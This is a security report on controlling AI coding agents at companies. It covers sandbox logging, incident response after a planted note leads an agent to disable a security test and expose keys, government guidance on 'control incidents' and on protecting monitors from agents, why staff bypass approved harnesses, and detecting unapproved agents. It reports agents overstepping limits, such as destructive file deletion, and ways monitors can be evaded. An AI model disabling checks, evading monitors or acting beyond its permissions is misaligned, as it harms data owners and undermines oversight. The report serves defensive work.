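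5. When the job ends, the changes come out as a patch. The signer decides on every file before the host writes any of them to the developer's copy.

The disabled test would probably get through the last step. The tool requires explicit consent for changes to certain sensitive files, such as build workflows and credentials, but not for changes to ordinary test files. The signer would record the changed file and would allow the change unless the company had written a rule about tests.

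If the signer stops responding, the host blocks all further actions. If the host can't save a record that a reviewer would need, it stops the microVM and notes the loss.

The developer tested these mechanisms with scripted checks, including attempts to contact an unlisted site and to send a credential in the wrong part of a request. All 13 checks passed, in 28.5 seconds including download and start-up. A demonstration produced 102 signed records, covering 7 commands and 39 connections. The tests did not include a determined opponent, and nobody has yet tested the system with a capable agent told to escape. The paper gives no speed benchmarks.

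Tests with malformed data found nine bugs, all since fixed. The worst could have sent a real credential to the wrong site while the record named only the permitted site. The record's signature would still have been valid, because signing protects a record from later changes but doesn't ensure that it was accurate when signed.

The system also has limits by design:

- It doesn't record activity inside the microVM. If the agent runs a script that runs a hundred commands, the log contains the one command that started the agent and whatever later crossed an exit.
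- It controls which sites the agent contacts but doesn't judge what the agent sends to a permitted one.
- In every published test, the signer ran under the same account as the host program. The agent couldn't forge a record, but another program under that account could.

Ghosh defends recording at the exits by arguing that hostile code could shut down or deceive a monitor running beside it. This is a good reason to trust the exit records more, but a weaker reason to have no monitor inside, because investigators still need to know what a script did before it reached an exit. A company could keep both and treat the inside records as less reliable.

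### Stopping the agent and revoking its authority

Suppose endpoint monitoring raises an alert about the cloud keys and the security team reacts at 10:20. The agent's repository token remains valid for another 40 minutes, until 11:00. OpenAI warns that ending a task may not invalidate a token already issued to another service, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already in progress.

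| At 10:20 the team | What ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the agent | New commands and edits on the laptop | Use of any copied token until 11:00; jobs that other systems have already accepted |
| Revokes the token | New requests to the repository, if the repository checks for revoked tokens | Commands on the laptop; requests for new tokens |
| Does both and blocks new tokens | The agent's work on the laptop and in the repository | Use of the developer's cloud key, if the script managed to copy it |

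An attacker who has a usable copy of the token and sends one request a second can send 2,400 requests in 40 minutes. Each request with this token could only read the parser project or propose changes to it, but the same delay with a token for the payment system could be very expensive.

Revocation may also take effect later than the team expects. Many systems check a token's signature and expiry time themselves, without contacting the authorisation server, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. A team can test for this in advance by revoking a token and then trying to use it. If the token still works, responders need another way to stop the agent, such as disabling its account in the target system.

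The full response has five steps, which partly overlap:

1. **Stop the work.** End every process the agent started, including background jobs and other agents it called. Pause a virtual machine rather than deleting it, because its disk and memory hold evidence.
2. **Revoke the authority.** Cancel the task, block new tokens, revoke existing ones, and replace every key the agent or its commands could have read.
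3. **Contain what it affected.** In the parser case, block the package in the company registry, lock the branch, isolate the laptop, and search for other machines that installed the same package.
4. **Verify the effects.** Check the repository, the cloud accounts and the network logs for what changed and what left.
5. **Restore and test.** Undo the changes, rebuild the environment from a reviewed image, fix the control that failed, and confirm that it now works.

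Containment has to target an agent's access rather than the machine it runs on. ExecutiveGov reports that the NIST workshop found that isolating one machine may not be enough when an agent works through several connected services. In Claude Cowork, administrators can disable one connector's write operations, remove a group's access, or turn off connectors for everyone, including in sessions already in progress. Clinton advises working out all three responses before an incident. When only one connector is bad, disabling its write operations is usually enough and lets other people keep working.

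Speed matters more than it does with a human insider. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute report in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, whereas the hostile script in the example needed only seconds. Some of the response therefore has to be automatic. OpenAI would limit automation to containment measures the company has approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous decisions to people. Pausing one agent is suitable for automation because a false alarm does little harm, but turning off every connector in the company probably isn't.

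Each production agent also needs a written plan that covers who responds, how they stop the agent and what must happen before it resumes. OpenAI recommends rehearsing the plan before giving agents broad autonomy, with drills that include a compromised tool and an attempt to send out sensitive data.

### The ten practices for agent incidents

The most detailed official guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. The practices are voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

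| Stage | Practice | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Minimal access, single-use environments, an egress allowlist and a fast way to stop agents |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Severity scores, drills, outside auditors and a channel for reports from third parties |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watching the model, harness, host and network, and placing canaries |
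| Detect | 4. Securing the monitors | Keeping agents away from monitors and logs, and testing the monitors by attacking them |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs, including refused tool calls |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stopping affected agents, pausing similar ones, revoking credentials and removing backdoors |
| Recover | 7. Checks before restart | Rebuilding from verified copies, testing the controls and replaying the incident against them |
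| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notifying everyone whose systems the agent exploited, even if they were not its final target |
| Report | 9. Government | Meeting legal duties, then reporting voluntarily to NIST and the NSA |
| Report | 10. The public | Sharing details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

A canary is a decoy, such as a fake cloud key, that no legitimate task would touch. In the parser example, a fake key beside the real ones would give the team an unambiguous alert as soon as anyone tried to use it. Canaries cost little, so they are a good first step for an ordinary company.

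The practices apply to what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits. A near-miss is an event that could easily have become a control incident. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so NIST, NSA and CISA don't count prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. If the parser agent disables the security test on its own initiative, the event can count as a control incident, but not if the agent does so because of the planted note.

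The distinction is useful to a laboratory that wants to know whether its model departs from instructions, but it doesn't help a responder at 10:20, who must restore the same test either way and may not have found the note yet. A company writing its own procedures would do better to use OpenAI's broader definition, which covers any failure or misuse that creates, or plausibly could create, an unauthorised effect. The team can work out the cause later, when it decides what to fix and whom to notify.

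NIST plans to issue more guidance. In November, its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on gaps in current practice. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to update the agency's main incident-response guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. NIST may also revise its log management guide.

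The workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities. A company whose agents run on a provider's systems should settle now how quickly the provider must report an incident, which logs it will hand over and how long it will keep them, because the company will have little leverage to negotiate once an incident has begun.

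## Why users bypass the approved harness

Hooks, managed settings and harness logs apply only when staff use the approved harness and keep its limits on. Employees who bypass it usually do so because they have work to finish and another route looks quicker. Security teams that find out why can often fix the cause. If they assume bad intent, they tend to add rules, which gives staff another reason to bypass the harness.

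Bypassing takes four forms.

| Behaviour | In the parser example | Usual reason | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using another product | The developer opens the project in an agent nobody has reviewed | The approved harness lacks something, or approval is slow | The harness's rules and logs |
| Using a personal account | The developer signs in to the approved product with a private subscription | The private account already works | Company terms for the data, company logs and perhaps the managed settings |
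| Building an agent | The developer writes a script that asks a model for commands and runs them | No available tool fits the job | The harness's controls, and often any record that the agent exists |
| Approving everything | The developer accepts every prompt unread, or turns the prompts off | Too many prompts, or blocked work | The human check, and the enforced limits too if the sandbox is off |

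A developer who approves everything is still using the approved harness, so a list of permitted products won't reveal the problem.

### Security rules compete with people's work

In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) challenged the idea that people who break password rules are careless. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction firm. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down. One employee said he had to because the company made him change his password every month. The rule was meant to limit the damage from a stolen password, but it led him to write his down, which made it easier to steal.

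Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle. Security staff who know little about people's work write rules that don't fit it. Employees find ways around those rules and start to take the other rules less seriously. The security staff conclude that employees can't be trusted and write stricter rules.

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) reports interviews with 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on the drawbacks and benefits to them personally. Beautement and colleagues conclude that people comply up to a point, then comply less, so an organisation should use its limited goodwill where compliance matters most. If they are right, an agent's approval prompts use up the same goodwill as password resets and training courses.

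*Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) cites Cormac Herley's argument that rejecting security advice can be economically rational for the user. Bentham's Gaze's *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020) treats employees as people with limited time and knowledge who rely more on rules of thumb than on careful calculation. A developer probably never works out how much time and effort a prompt takes, and after a few weeks of harmless prompts, clicking "yes" has become a rule of thumb.

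Many people who break a security rule still care about security. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, attributes non-compliance to a perceived conflict between security and productive work. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed 118 interviews at a multinational company and found that employees who can't comply with a rule devise their own protection instead of ignoring security. Similarly, a developer using an agent might copy the project folder before turning off the sandbox. The copy protects the code but not the keys elsewhere on the laptop.

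Security managers don't always accept this explanation. Hielscher, Menges and colleagues (2023) studied the views of chief information security officers and took their paper's title from one of those views, *Employees Who Don't Accept the Time Security Takes Are Not Aware Enough*. According to *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team* (2024), security chiefs tend to treat training as a quick fix for procedures that are hard to use. Some of the awareness managers interviewed for that study had concluded that communication can't repair a broken process, and had started asking why people broke the rules.

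All of these studies concern passwords and office policies, and most rely on interviews. They are better evidence of people's motives than of how common each behavior is.

### What the surveys counted

The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, including 32,352 employees. Among employees who used AI at work, 44% had used it in ways that broke their organisation's policies or guidelines, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

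Both figures include people who did so only rarely. The share who did so at least sometimes was 31% for breaking policy and 42% for hiding their use. The survey was anonymous, but the researchers think people may still have understated their behaviour. The University of Melbourne team worked independently, with funding from the university and the consultancy KPMG.

Three surveys from 2026 come from companies that sell related products. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) is from a seller of identity software. Janke (2026), in *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*, reports a survey for PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) covers one by BlackFog, which sells protection against data theft. IBM, which sells AI tools to companies, sponsored another, described by Lawrence,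 in *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?*

| Source | Sponsor | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees in 47 countries who use AI at work | Had used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | 44% |
| Okta | Okta | 492 knowledge workers in seven countries | Had ever used an AI tool for work without explicit approval from IT or security | 52% |
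| Janke | PagerDuty | 1,250 office staff outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Had used AI tools at work despite believing that policy did not permit them | 66% |
| IT Brief New Zealand | BlackFog | 2,000 employees of UK and US companies with more than 500 staff | Use AI tools at work that their employer has not approved | 49% |
| Lawrence | IBM | 1,000 US office workers | Rely only on AI tools their employer provides | 22% |

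These percentages can't be averaged or read as a trend, because each survey asked something different. Okta's figure includes people who tried a chatbot once at a company with no approval process. PagerDuty's includes only people who thought they were breaking a rule, yet it is the highest. IBM's result doesn't mean that the other 78% broke a rule, since a fifth of its respondents didn't use AI at work and some employers allow outside tools.

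The surveys also contain little evidence about agents. Canale and Soulis's *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes the first wave of unapproved AI as conversational, with employees pasting text into a chatbot. The global study fits that description, since the tools its respondents used most were general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT. PagerDuty's survey left out IT staff, who include many of the people most likely to run a coding agent. Okta asked about agents, but its questions gave Microsoft Copilot as an example, which many people use as a chatbot. The closest evidence comes from BlackFog's survey, in which 51% said they had connected AI tools to other work systems without IT's approval.

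The best evidence from outside the industry supports this. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, draws on interviews with 32 senior staff at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. The interviews finished in April 2026. Participants at all but one organisation described unapproved AI use as common, but none reported an unapproved agent. The researchers acknowledge that senior staff may not know what their developers run.

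The surveys can therefore explain why people choose an unapproved product or account, since their reasons are probably the same for agents as for chatbots. Chatbot users rarely have to approve a command, though, so the surveys can't explain why people approve all of an agent's requests without reading them.

### Slow approval

In Okta's survey, 57% of those who gave reasons for using unapproved tools said the approval process was too slow or difficult. Clinton also attributes most shadow adoption at companies to a slow approved path.

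Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found causes that a security team can't fix alone. Some of the operators plan their spending in four- or five-year regulatory cycles, so they may have no budget for a tool that appears mid-cycle. Staff used their own subscriptions, and some managers tolerated this until a company product arrived.

By the time several organisations introduced an approved tool, people had often formed the habit of using another, and they kept using it as well. Okta's results suggest why. Among respondents, 80% said using their own account was easier, and 78% said their team already used the tool and considered it normal. Respondents could give several reasons, so the figures don't show which one mattered most. Still, faster reviews solve only part of the problem if the approved harness remains awkward to sign in to.

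### Weaker models and missing features

Nearly 40% of the workers in IBM's survey preferred outside AI tools for their better features, and 49% of those in Okta's said the approved tools didn't meet their needs. Neither survey separated complaints about a weaker model from complaints about a missing feature. To fix the first, the company has to approve a better model, while the second may only require an addition to the harness, such as a connector to the ticket system.

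Sometimes the approved tool already has what staff want, but nobody has told them. When employees at one of the Australian operators asked for ChatGPT or Claude, the security team pointed out that they could turn on some of those models in the company's Copilot.

Employees often use personal accounts on products the company has already approved. In BlackFog's survey, 34% of respondents used a free version of a company-approved tool. The survey doesn't give their reasons, but some may have lacked a licence and others may already have been signed in at home. Personal and company accounts look almost the same to the employee, so a rule that names only the product is easy to break by accident.

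Employees can also build their own agent because the approved harness lacks a feature. Canale and Soulis argue that small tools now take almost no effort to create, because an employee who once had to find and install someone else's software can have an agent write some. They acknowledge mixed evidence on whether AI speeds up expert programmers. In one randomised trial, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, while an earlier experiment on a simple, well-defined task found a 55.8% speedup. Canale and Soulis reply that the relevant measure is the effort needed to make a tool good enough for one person, such as a short script that calls a model.

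People often have good reasons for building their own agents, so their efforts are worth redirecting. At Anthropic, according to Clinton, compliance staff who are not engineers used Claude Code to build agents that answer security questionnaires and flag changes in suppliers' terms. The staff built these agents on an internal platform for business applications, where the security team could see them. An analyst at a company without such a platform might build the same agent on a laptop, with a personal key.

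### Approval fatigue

Reading one approval prompt takes little time, but a day's worth adds up. Suppose a coding agent asks its developer for approval 80 times a day and the developer takes 15 seconds to read each request properly. That comes to 80 × 15 = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes a day. Suppose also that one request in 1,000 would cause real harm if approved. The developer then sees a harmful request about every 1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5 working days, and spends a little over four hours reading prompts for each one.

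Reading these prompts usually has no visible result. If important prompts arrive at random, about two working weeks in three contain none. A developer who approves every prompt without reading it saves 20 minutes a day and usually sees nothing go wrong, which encourages them to keep doing it.

For the security team at a company with 100 such developers, the total is 8,000 prompts a day, of which eight matter. Stopping a production key from leaking is well worth four hours of a developer's time, so reading every prompt can be worthwhile for the company even though it feels pointless to each developer. The compliance budget predicts poor compliance in this situation, because the developer does the work and the company gets the benefit.

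Removing harmless prompts helps much more than urging people to concentrate. If the sandbox and permission rules cut the number of prompts to four a day without removing any important ones, the developer spends one minute a day on prompts, and one prompt in 50 matters.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, covering 13 harnesses between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a flaw without showing any harm. In 105 reports, the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the problem. In 80, the user had set the harness to approve actions automatically, a setting often called "YOLO mode". Zhong and colleagues say that people accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session.

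In 31 reports, the permission prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In one example, Codex asked permission to run a dense block of shell code that only replaced a word in one file. Reading more carefully would help little in such cases, because the prompt shows the command but not its effect.

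Most of the 290 reports came from GitHub issues, where people write about things that went wrong. Nobody counted the sessions in which automatic approval caused no harm, so the reports can't show how often it causes harm. For the same reason, the 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex don't show that either product is more dangerous than a harness with fewer users.

Interruptions can also make people stop using a system. *The usability canary in the security coal mine* (2016) describes a study of a US government organisation in which employees coped with burdensome sign-ins by using some services less or not at all. An employee who tires of the approved harness has an easier option, which is to use another agent for the same work.

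### Limits that block legitimate work

Before OpenAI built a Windows sandbox for Codex, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even one that only read a file, or turn on Full Access. Wiesen calls the first option inefficient and says the second removed friction but reduced oversight.

He gives no figures on how many users chose each setting, but the incentives clearly favored Full Access. Developers who picked careful approval lost much of the benefit of having an agent, while Full Access provided that benefit immediately, with harm that might come later or never. OpenAI offered both settings, so choosing Full Access broke no rule unless the employer had prohibited it.

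The sandbox gave developers a middle option, and its design shows how a team can choose deliberately when to interrupt users. It interrupts developers for administrator approval during set-up, because the network limits depend on it, but grants the slower read permissions in the background so that they don't have to wait.

A sandbox that fits the work badly can create the same dilemma. Zhong and colleagues found a poor fit in 41 of the reports they reviewed. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or access to graphics processors, while others let the agent delete files inside the boundary. When a command fails in the sandbox, many harnesses offer to run it again outside, and after enough of these offers, users turn the sandbox off.

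Suppose the tests for the parser bug need a small database that runs on the same laptop, and the sandbox blocks the connection. The developer needs an exception for one local address. If getting it takes a week and switching to `danger-full-access` takes a second, many developers will switch. A company can avoid this by running a few typical projects in the sandbox before releasing it, and by giving developers someone who can approve a narrow exception the same day.

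Zhong and colleagues also built YoloFS, a file system meant to interrupt users less while keeping them in control. It holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts or rejects them, and asks during the work only about sensitive access, such as reading a private key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. YoloFS can undo changes to files on a Linux machine, but not a sent email or a payment.

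### Unclear rules

Many employees don't know what their company allows. In the global study, 41% said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, 6% said it had a ban, 34% said it had neither and 19% didn't know. Among those who used AI at work, 56% had used a tool without knowing whether they were allowed to. Executives tend to overestimate how clear their AI policies are. In Okta's survey, 65% of executives called them very clear, compared with 43% of knowledge workers.

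Unclear rules probably account for less of the bypassing than these figures suggest. Only 6% of Okta's respondents said they used an unapproved tool because they didn't know they needed approval. Most people seem to know a rule exists but not to be sure what it covers.

Agents make this uncertainty worse because their abilities change after approval. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard that suppliers were switching on unassessed AI features in products the organisations already used. Employees then used an approved product, with data they were allowed to see, in a way nobody had approved. A policy limited to "use approved tools" doesn't settle whether such use is allowed. A developer needs to know which harness, account and data are allowed, and what the agent may do without asking.

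Training alone may not fix the problem either. In the global study, employees with AI training were more likely than others to use AI inappropriately or complacently (63% compared with 46%), and the gap remained after controlling for how often people used AI. The researchers suggest that confident users may feel entitled to decide for themselves.

### Dislike of being monitored

The approved harness may record prompts, tool calls and approvals, while a personal account sends the employer nothing. That gives some people a reason to prefer the personal account even when the approved harness is just as good.

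The evidence for this motive is mostly indirect. Among employees in PagerDuty's survey who used AI for a work task, a third said they would hide that use to avoid scrutiny from managers, and 30% said they would do so because of restrictive policies or fear of colleagues' judgement. In the global study, about two in five employees in organisations that use AI said it had increased monitoring and surveillance at work. But people also hide AI use to take credit for the work, or because they worry that it makes them look replaceable. None of these surveys included a question about leaving an approved tool because of its logs.

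Adams and Sasse studied a technology company that required individual passwords partly so that it could trace who did what. Most users hadn't considered that anyone might track them. The only one who had made the connection used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that those colleagues would take the blame if something went wrong.

A company can't run agents safely without records, so it can't remove this cause completely. But it can tell staff what it records, who may read the records and why, and then keep to those limits. Employees who learn that their manager has been reading their prompts to judge their performance will have good reason to use unapproved tools instead.

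### Managers who exempt themselves

In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents believed that their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders. This perception could be wrong, but 78% of the senior leaders surveyed shared it. BlackFog found that 69% of presidents and top executives thought speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff.

Managers can also weaken a rule without breaking it themselves. At some of the Australian operators, staff took executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment before any policy existed. In BlackFog's survey, 21% of respondents thought their employer would overlook the use of unapproved tools if the work was finished on time. An employee who expects this has a reason to put the deadline ahead of the rule, since missing the deadline is usually what has consequences.

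Technical staff can also exempt themselves from the controls. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues report that administrators who could install anything sometimes deployed AI tools without seeking approval. An agent running under an administrator's account can do far more damage than one under an ordinary employee's. The people who can most easily bypass the controls are therefore often those whose agents most need them, so managed settings should cover their machines too.

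### When a limit should stay

Some limits that people dislike are still useful. A Cursor user in the 290-report review turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The protection was blocking legitimate work when the user removed it, but it would also have prevented the loss. In 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, nobody could fully repair the damage.

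Employees are also poor judges of risks that fall on others. In BlackFog's survey, 60% agreed that unapproved tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines. Employees benefit from meeting the deadline, but much of the harm from a leak falls on the customers whose data is exposed. Herley's argument explains why an individual might reasonably ignore a rule, but it doesn't follow that the company should drop the rule.

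Strict limits can sometimes work. The one Australian operator that reported no unapproved AI use attributed this to blocking such tools early and comprehensively. It may have missed what people did on their phones, where participants at other organisations expected a ban to push them. But it blocked the tools before people got into the habit of using them, and the organisations that waited found that habit hard to break.

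In the global study, however, behaviour such as uploading company information to public AI tools was most common where employees reported a ban on generative AI (67%) and least common where there was no policy (33%). Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. The survey can't establish that a ban causes the behaviour, because a company may have introduced one after discovering that staff were uploading its data.

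Security research suggests that people accept inconvenient controls more readily when they understand the reason for them. Security was generally weak at the construction firm that Adams and Sasse studied, but the threats were obvious, and employees took exemplary care of their own passwords. A developer who has seen how an attacker can use a planted note to steal a key is more likely to accept a blocked download than one who has only seen the error message.

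A company should judge a request for an exception by what could go wrong as well as by how much time it would save. A developer whose tests need one local database should get access to it quickly, because the exception is narrow and the company can withdraw it. If the developer wants the agent to merge its own parser fixes because reviews take two days, the company should speed up the reviews but still require them.

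## Finding unapproved agents and responding to them

A security team can fix a slow approval process or a missing feature only if it knows which employees are using unapproved agents because of it. An unapproved agent sends no records to the company's SIEM, so the team has to look for traces of it on laptops, on the network and in company accounts.

Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8% of developers had installed an MCP server, 43% used more than one AI coding tool and 37% used at least three. One in seven of those with MCP servers had at least one security problem in their set-up. In a separate analysis of companies that were helping Snyk design its product, 22.8% of developers had installed a skill, a file of instructions that shapes how an agent behaves. Snyk sells products that detect these tools, and its sample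 included early adopters. It doesn't report how many of the tools employers had approved.

Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) covers a later Snyk report on code repositories, which found an agent framework or an MCP server in 1,004 of 3,044 accounts (33%). Searching repositories finds agents that a company's developers are building, but misses any that run on a laptop and never add their code to a project.

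### What each kind of evidence shows

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Software inventory | Installed products and their versions | Scripts that have no installer; whether anyone uses the product |
| Configuration files | Connected MCP servers, the address of the model service, automatic approval | Whether the agent has run lately |
| Running processes | The program, its user and the commands it starts | Agents that stopped before the check |
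| Network traffic | Connections to known model services, and how much data left | The program behind a connection; models that run on the laptop |
| Identity logs | Company sign-ins, permissions granted to outside apps, use of company credentials | Personal accounts; whether a person or an agent used a credential |
| Spending records | Subscriptions and model charges that the company paid for | Free tools, and subscriptions that employees pay for themselves |

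Off-the-shelf agents are the easiest to find. Microsoft has a preview feature in Defender, its security software for devices, that looks for a fixed list of agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw, and for their MCP settings. It counts one agent for each combination of user, device and agent type, so a user who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one device appears as a single entry. Microsoft also lets security teams see whether an agent is set to approve its own actions, which helps them find developers who have turned off the approved harness's prompts.

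Identity logs are most useful for agents connected to company services. When an employee lets an outside app read their company email, the sign-on system normally records the permission. In *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, Bello and Hastings (2026) describe tools that check the settings of cloud applications and can reveal unmanaged AI plug-ins and integrations with too much access. They note that identity controls don't govern personal AI accounts directly, although tighter permissions reduce the amount of valuable data that anyone can copy into those accounts.

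Spending records are an easy place to start, because finance staff can search expense claims for the names of AI companies. A charge shows that someone bought access to a model, but not whether they used it for an agent or a chatbot.

Tools that inspect outgoing data can also help find unapproved agents. At one of the Australian operators that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied, such a tool raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. These alerts warn that sensitive material may be leaving, but an agent that edits local files or calls an internal system may never trigger one.

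A home-made agent leaves the fewest traces. Suppose the developer with the parser bug writes a short Python script that uses a personal key to send the task to a model, then runs the commands the model returns. The software inventory lists only Python, the repository's log shows the developer's normal sign-ins, and the company receives no bill for the model. The company can detect the agent only by what the script does while it runs and which service it contacts.

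### The behavioural twin

The script holds a connection to an outside service and runs commands between messages. Canale and Soulis argue that such behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent, because every agent has a behavioural twin, the same program talking to a non-AI service. If the developer replaced the model's address with that of a package index, the script would become ordinary automation with the same processes and pattern of connections.

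They describe what an observer can learn about a running program p as a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is the behaviour of program p, such as the commands it starts and the number and timing of its connections. Its identity, ι(p), is the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Programs a and b are twins if β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector that uses only β must give the same answer for both, so if a is an agent and b is not, it either misses a or raises a false alarm about b.

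This follows from logic alone, but its practical importance depends on how many ordinary programs come close to being twins. On a developer's laptop, many do. Installing a package with `npm`, for example, can download files over an encrypted connection and run scripts in a shell. Canale and Soulis accept that finer details might separate agents from their twins, since models send their answers in a recognisable stream and an agent often runs a command just after an answer ends. They did not test a detector that uses such details.

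### How Agent Detector performed

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source tool that scans Windows laptops every hour and checks both identity and behaviour. Its catalogue covers 39 AI tools and has 184 entries for model services and related sites. To find a home-made agent, it looks for a program that is connected to a known model service and has started a shell or another interpreter. It also uses evidence from configuration files, installation records and Windows' history of which programs have run.

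They tested it on one workstation with three groups of programs:

- 12 synthetic agents. Most contacted a real model service with an invalid key, so that no model replied, and sent harmless commands to a shell.
- 3 AI components that are not agents by themselves, such as an MCP server running alone.
- 9 benign workloads, made up of three behavioural twins and six ordinary developer tasks.

For comparison, they wrote two rules that use only behaviour. The narrow rule flags an interpreter, such as Python, that has an encrypted web connection and has started a shell. The broad rule flags any program that meets both conditions. They ran everything five times and counted a program as flagged if a detector caught it in most runs.

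| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | AI components found (of 3) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an `npm` installation. They also missed an agent that used a model on the same machine and another that controlled a browser instead of a shell.

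Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its reliability. It detected two of the agents in only three of five runs, and in a repeat with administrator rights it found 11 of the 12. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the tool after earlier runs on the same programs exposed mistakes, so some of the test cases were not new. With only 12 agents, the 95% confidence interval for the share it detects runs from 74% to 100%. The test is good evidence that behavioural rules confuse agents with their twins, but it can't be used to predict the error rate across a company's laptops.

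A typical scan with the tool took 154 milliseconds, and hourly scans would use less than ten seconds of processor time a day.

### Agents that a scan misses

The test also favoured the detector because each scan came within seconds of an agent starting. For a harder test, Canale and Soulis ran an agent that contacted its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. They scanned at 40 random moments and found the agent 15 times.

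If an agent like this works all day, hourly scans will probably find it. Assuming the scans are independent, the chance that eight of them all miss it is (25/40)⁸, or about 2%. A script that runs for five minutes a day is much harder to catch. An hourly scan falls within those five minutes about one day in 12, and then has a 15 in 40 chance of detecting the script, so the daily chance is about 3%. After 20 working days, the chance that the team has found it is slightly under 50%.

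The tool also loses the ability to identify some connections while they are still open. Many model providers share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the tool relies on Windows' temporary record of recent name lookups to tell which service a program is using. For the four such providers in the test, that record lasted about one to five minutes. An agent that keeps one connection open for an hour will usually escape an hourly scan. Anthropic avoids this problem by publishing addresses reserved for its own service.

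Continuous monitoring of new processes and name lookups would catch more short-lived agents, but it produces far more data. Canale and Soulis did not test it. No scan of a laptop's main operating system will reliably find agents inside virtual machines, in a provider's cloud, on personal devices, or behind a model service that the catalogue doesn't list. Approved agents often run in virtual machines too, so the team should use the harness's records to count them. It should also investigate any laptop that stops sending scan reports.

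A scan can also suggest that someone is using an agent when nobody is. On the test workstation, a scan with administrator rights reported two background services as active, one from Claude Desktop and one from the Codex app. Both run whether or not anyone is using the product, so the team should ask the employee what the tool is for before assuming that they broke a rule.

### Whether unapproved tools multiply

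Agents can leave behind scripts, scheduled tasks and MCP servers that nobody approved. Some of these call a model themselves and could create more. Canale and Soulis express the worry as an equation:

Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

- Xₜ is the number of unapproved artefacts (scripts, automations and so on) in month t.
- δ is the share that disappears each month, because the company retires them or people abandon them.
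- φ is the share that are agentic, meaning they can create more artefacts without a person.
- σ is the number of new artefacts that each agentic one creates in a month.
- Aₜ is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent.
- ρ is the number of artefacts each of those employees creates in a month.

If σφ is greater than δ, the artefacts reproduce faster than they disappear and the total grows exponentially. If σφ is smaller, the total settles at a fixed level.

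In a hypothetical company, 100 employees use unapproved agents and 2,000 artefacts already exist. Each of these employees adds half an artefact a month, so ρA = 50. One artefact in five is agentic, and each agentic artefact creates a new artefact every two months, so σφ = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The two columns differ only in how many artefacts disappear.

| Month | Growth: δ = 0.05 | Decline: δ = 0.15 |
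|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1.05 × 2,000 + 50 = 2,150 | 0.95 × 2,000 + 50 = 1,950 |
| 12 | 4,388 | 1,540 |
| 24 | 8,675 | 1,292 |
| Long run | No limit | 1,000 |

Even in the declining case, 1,000 artefacts remain, because employees make new ones as fast as old ones disappear. To get below that level, the company has to reduce the need for unapproved agents as well as find the artefacts.

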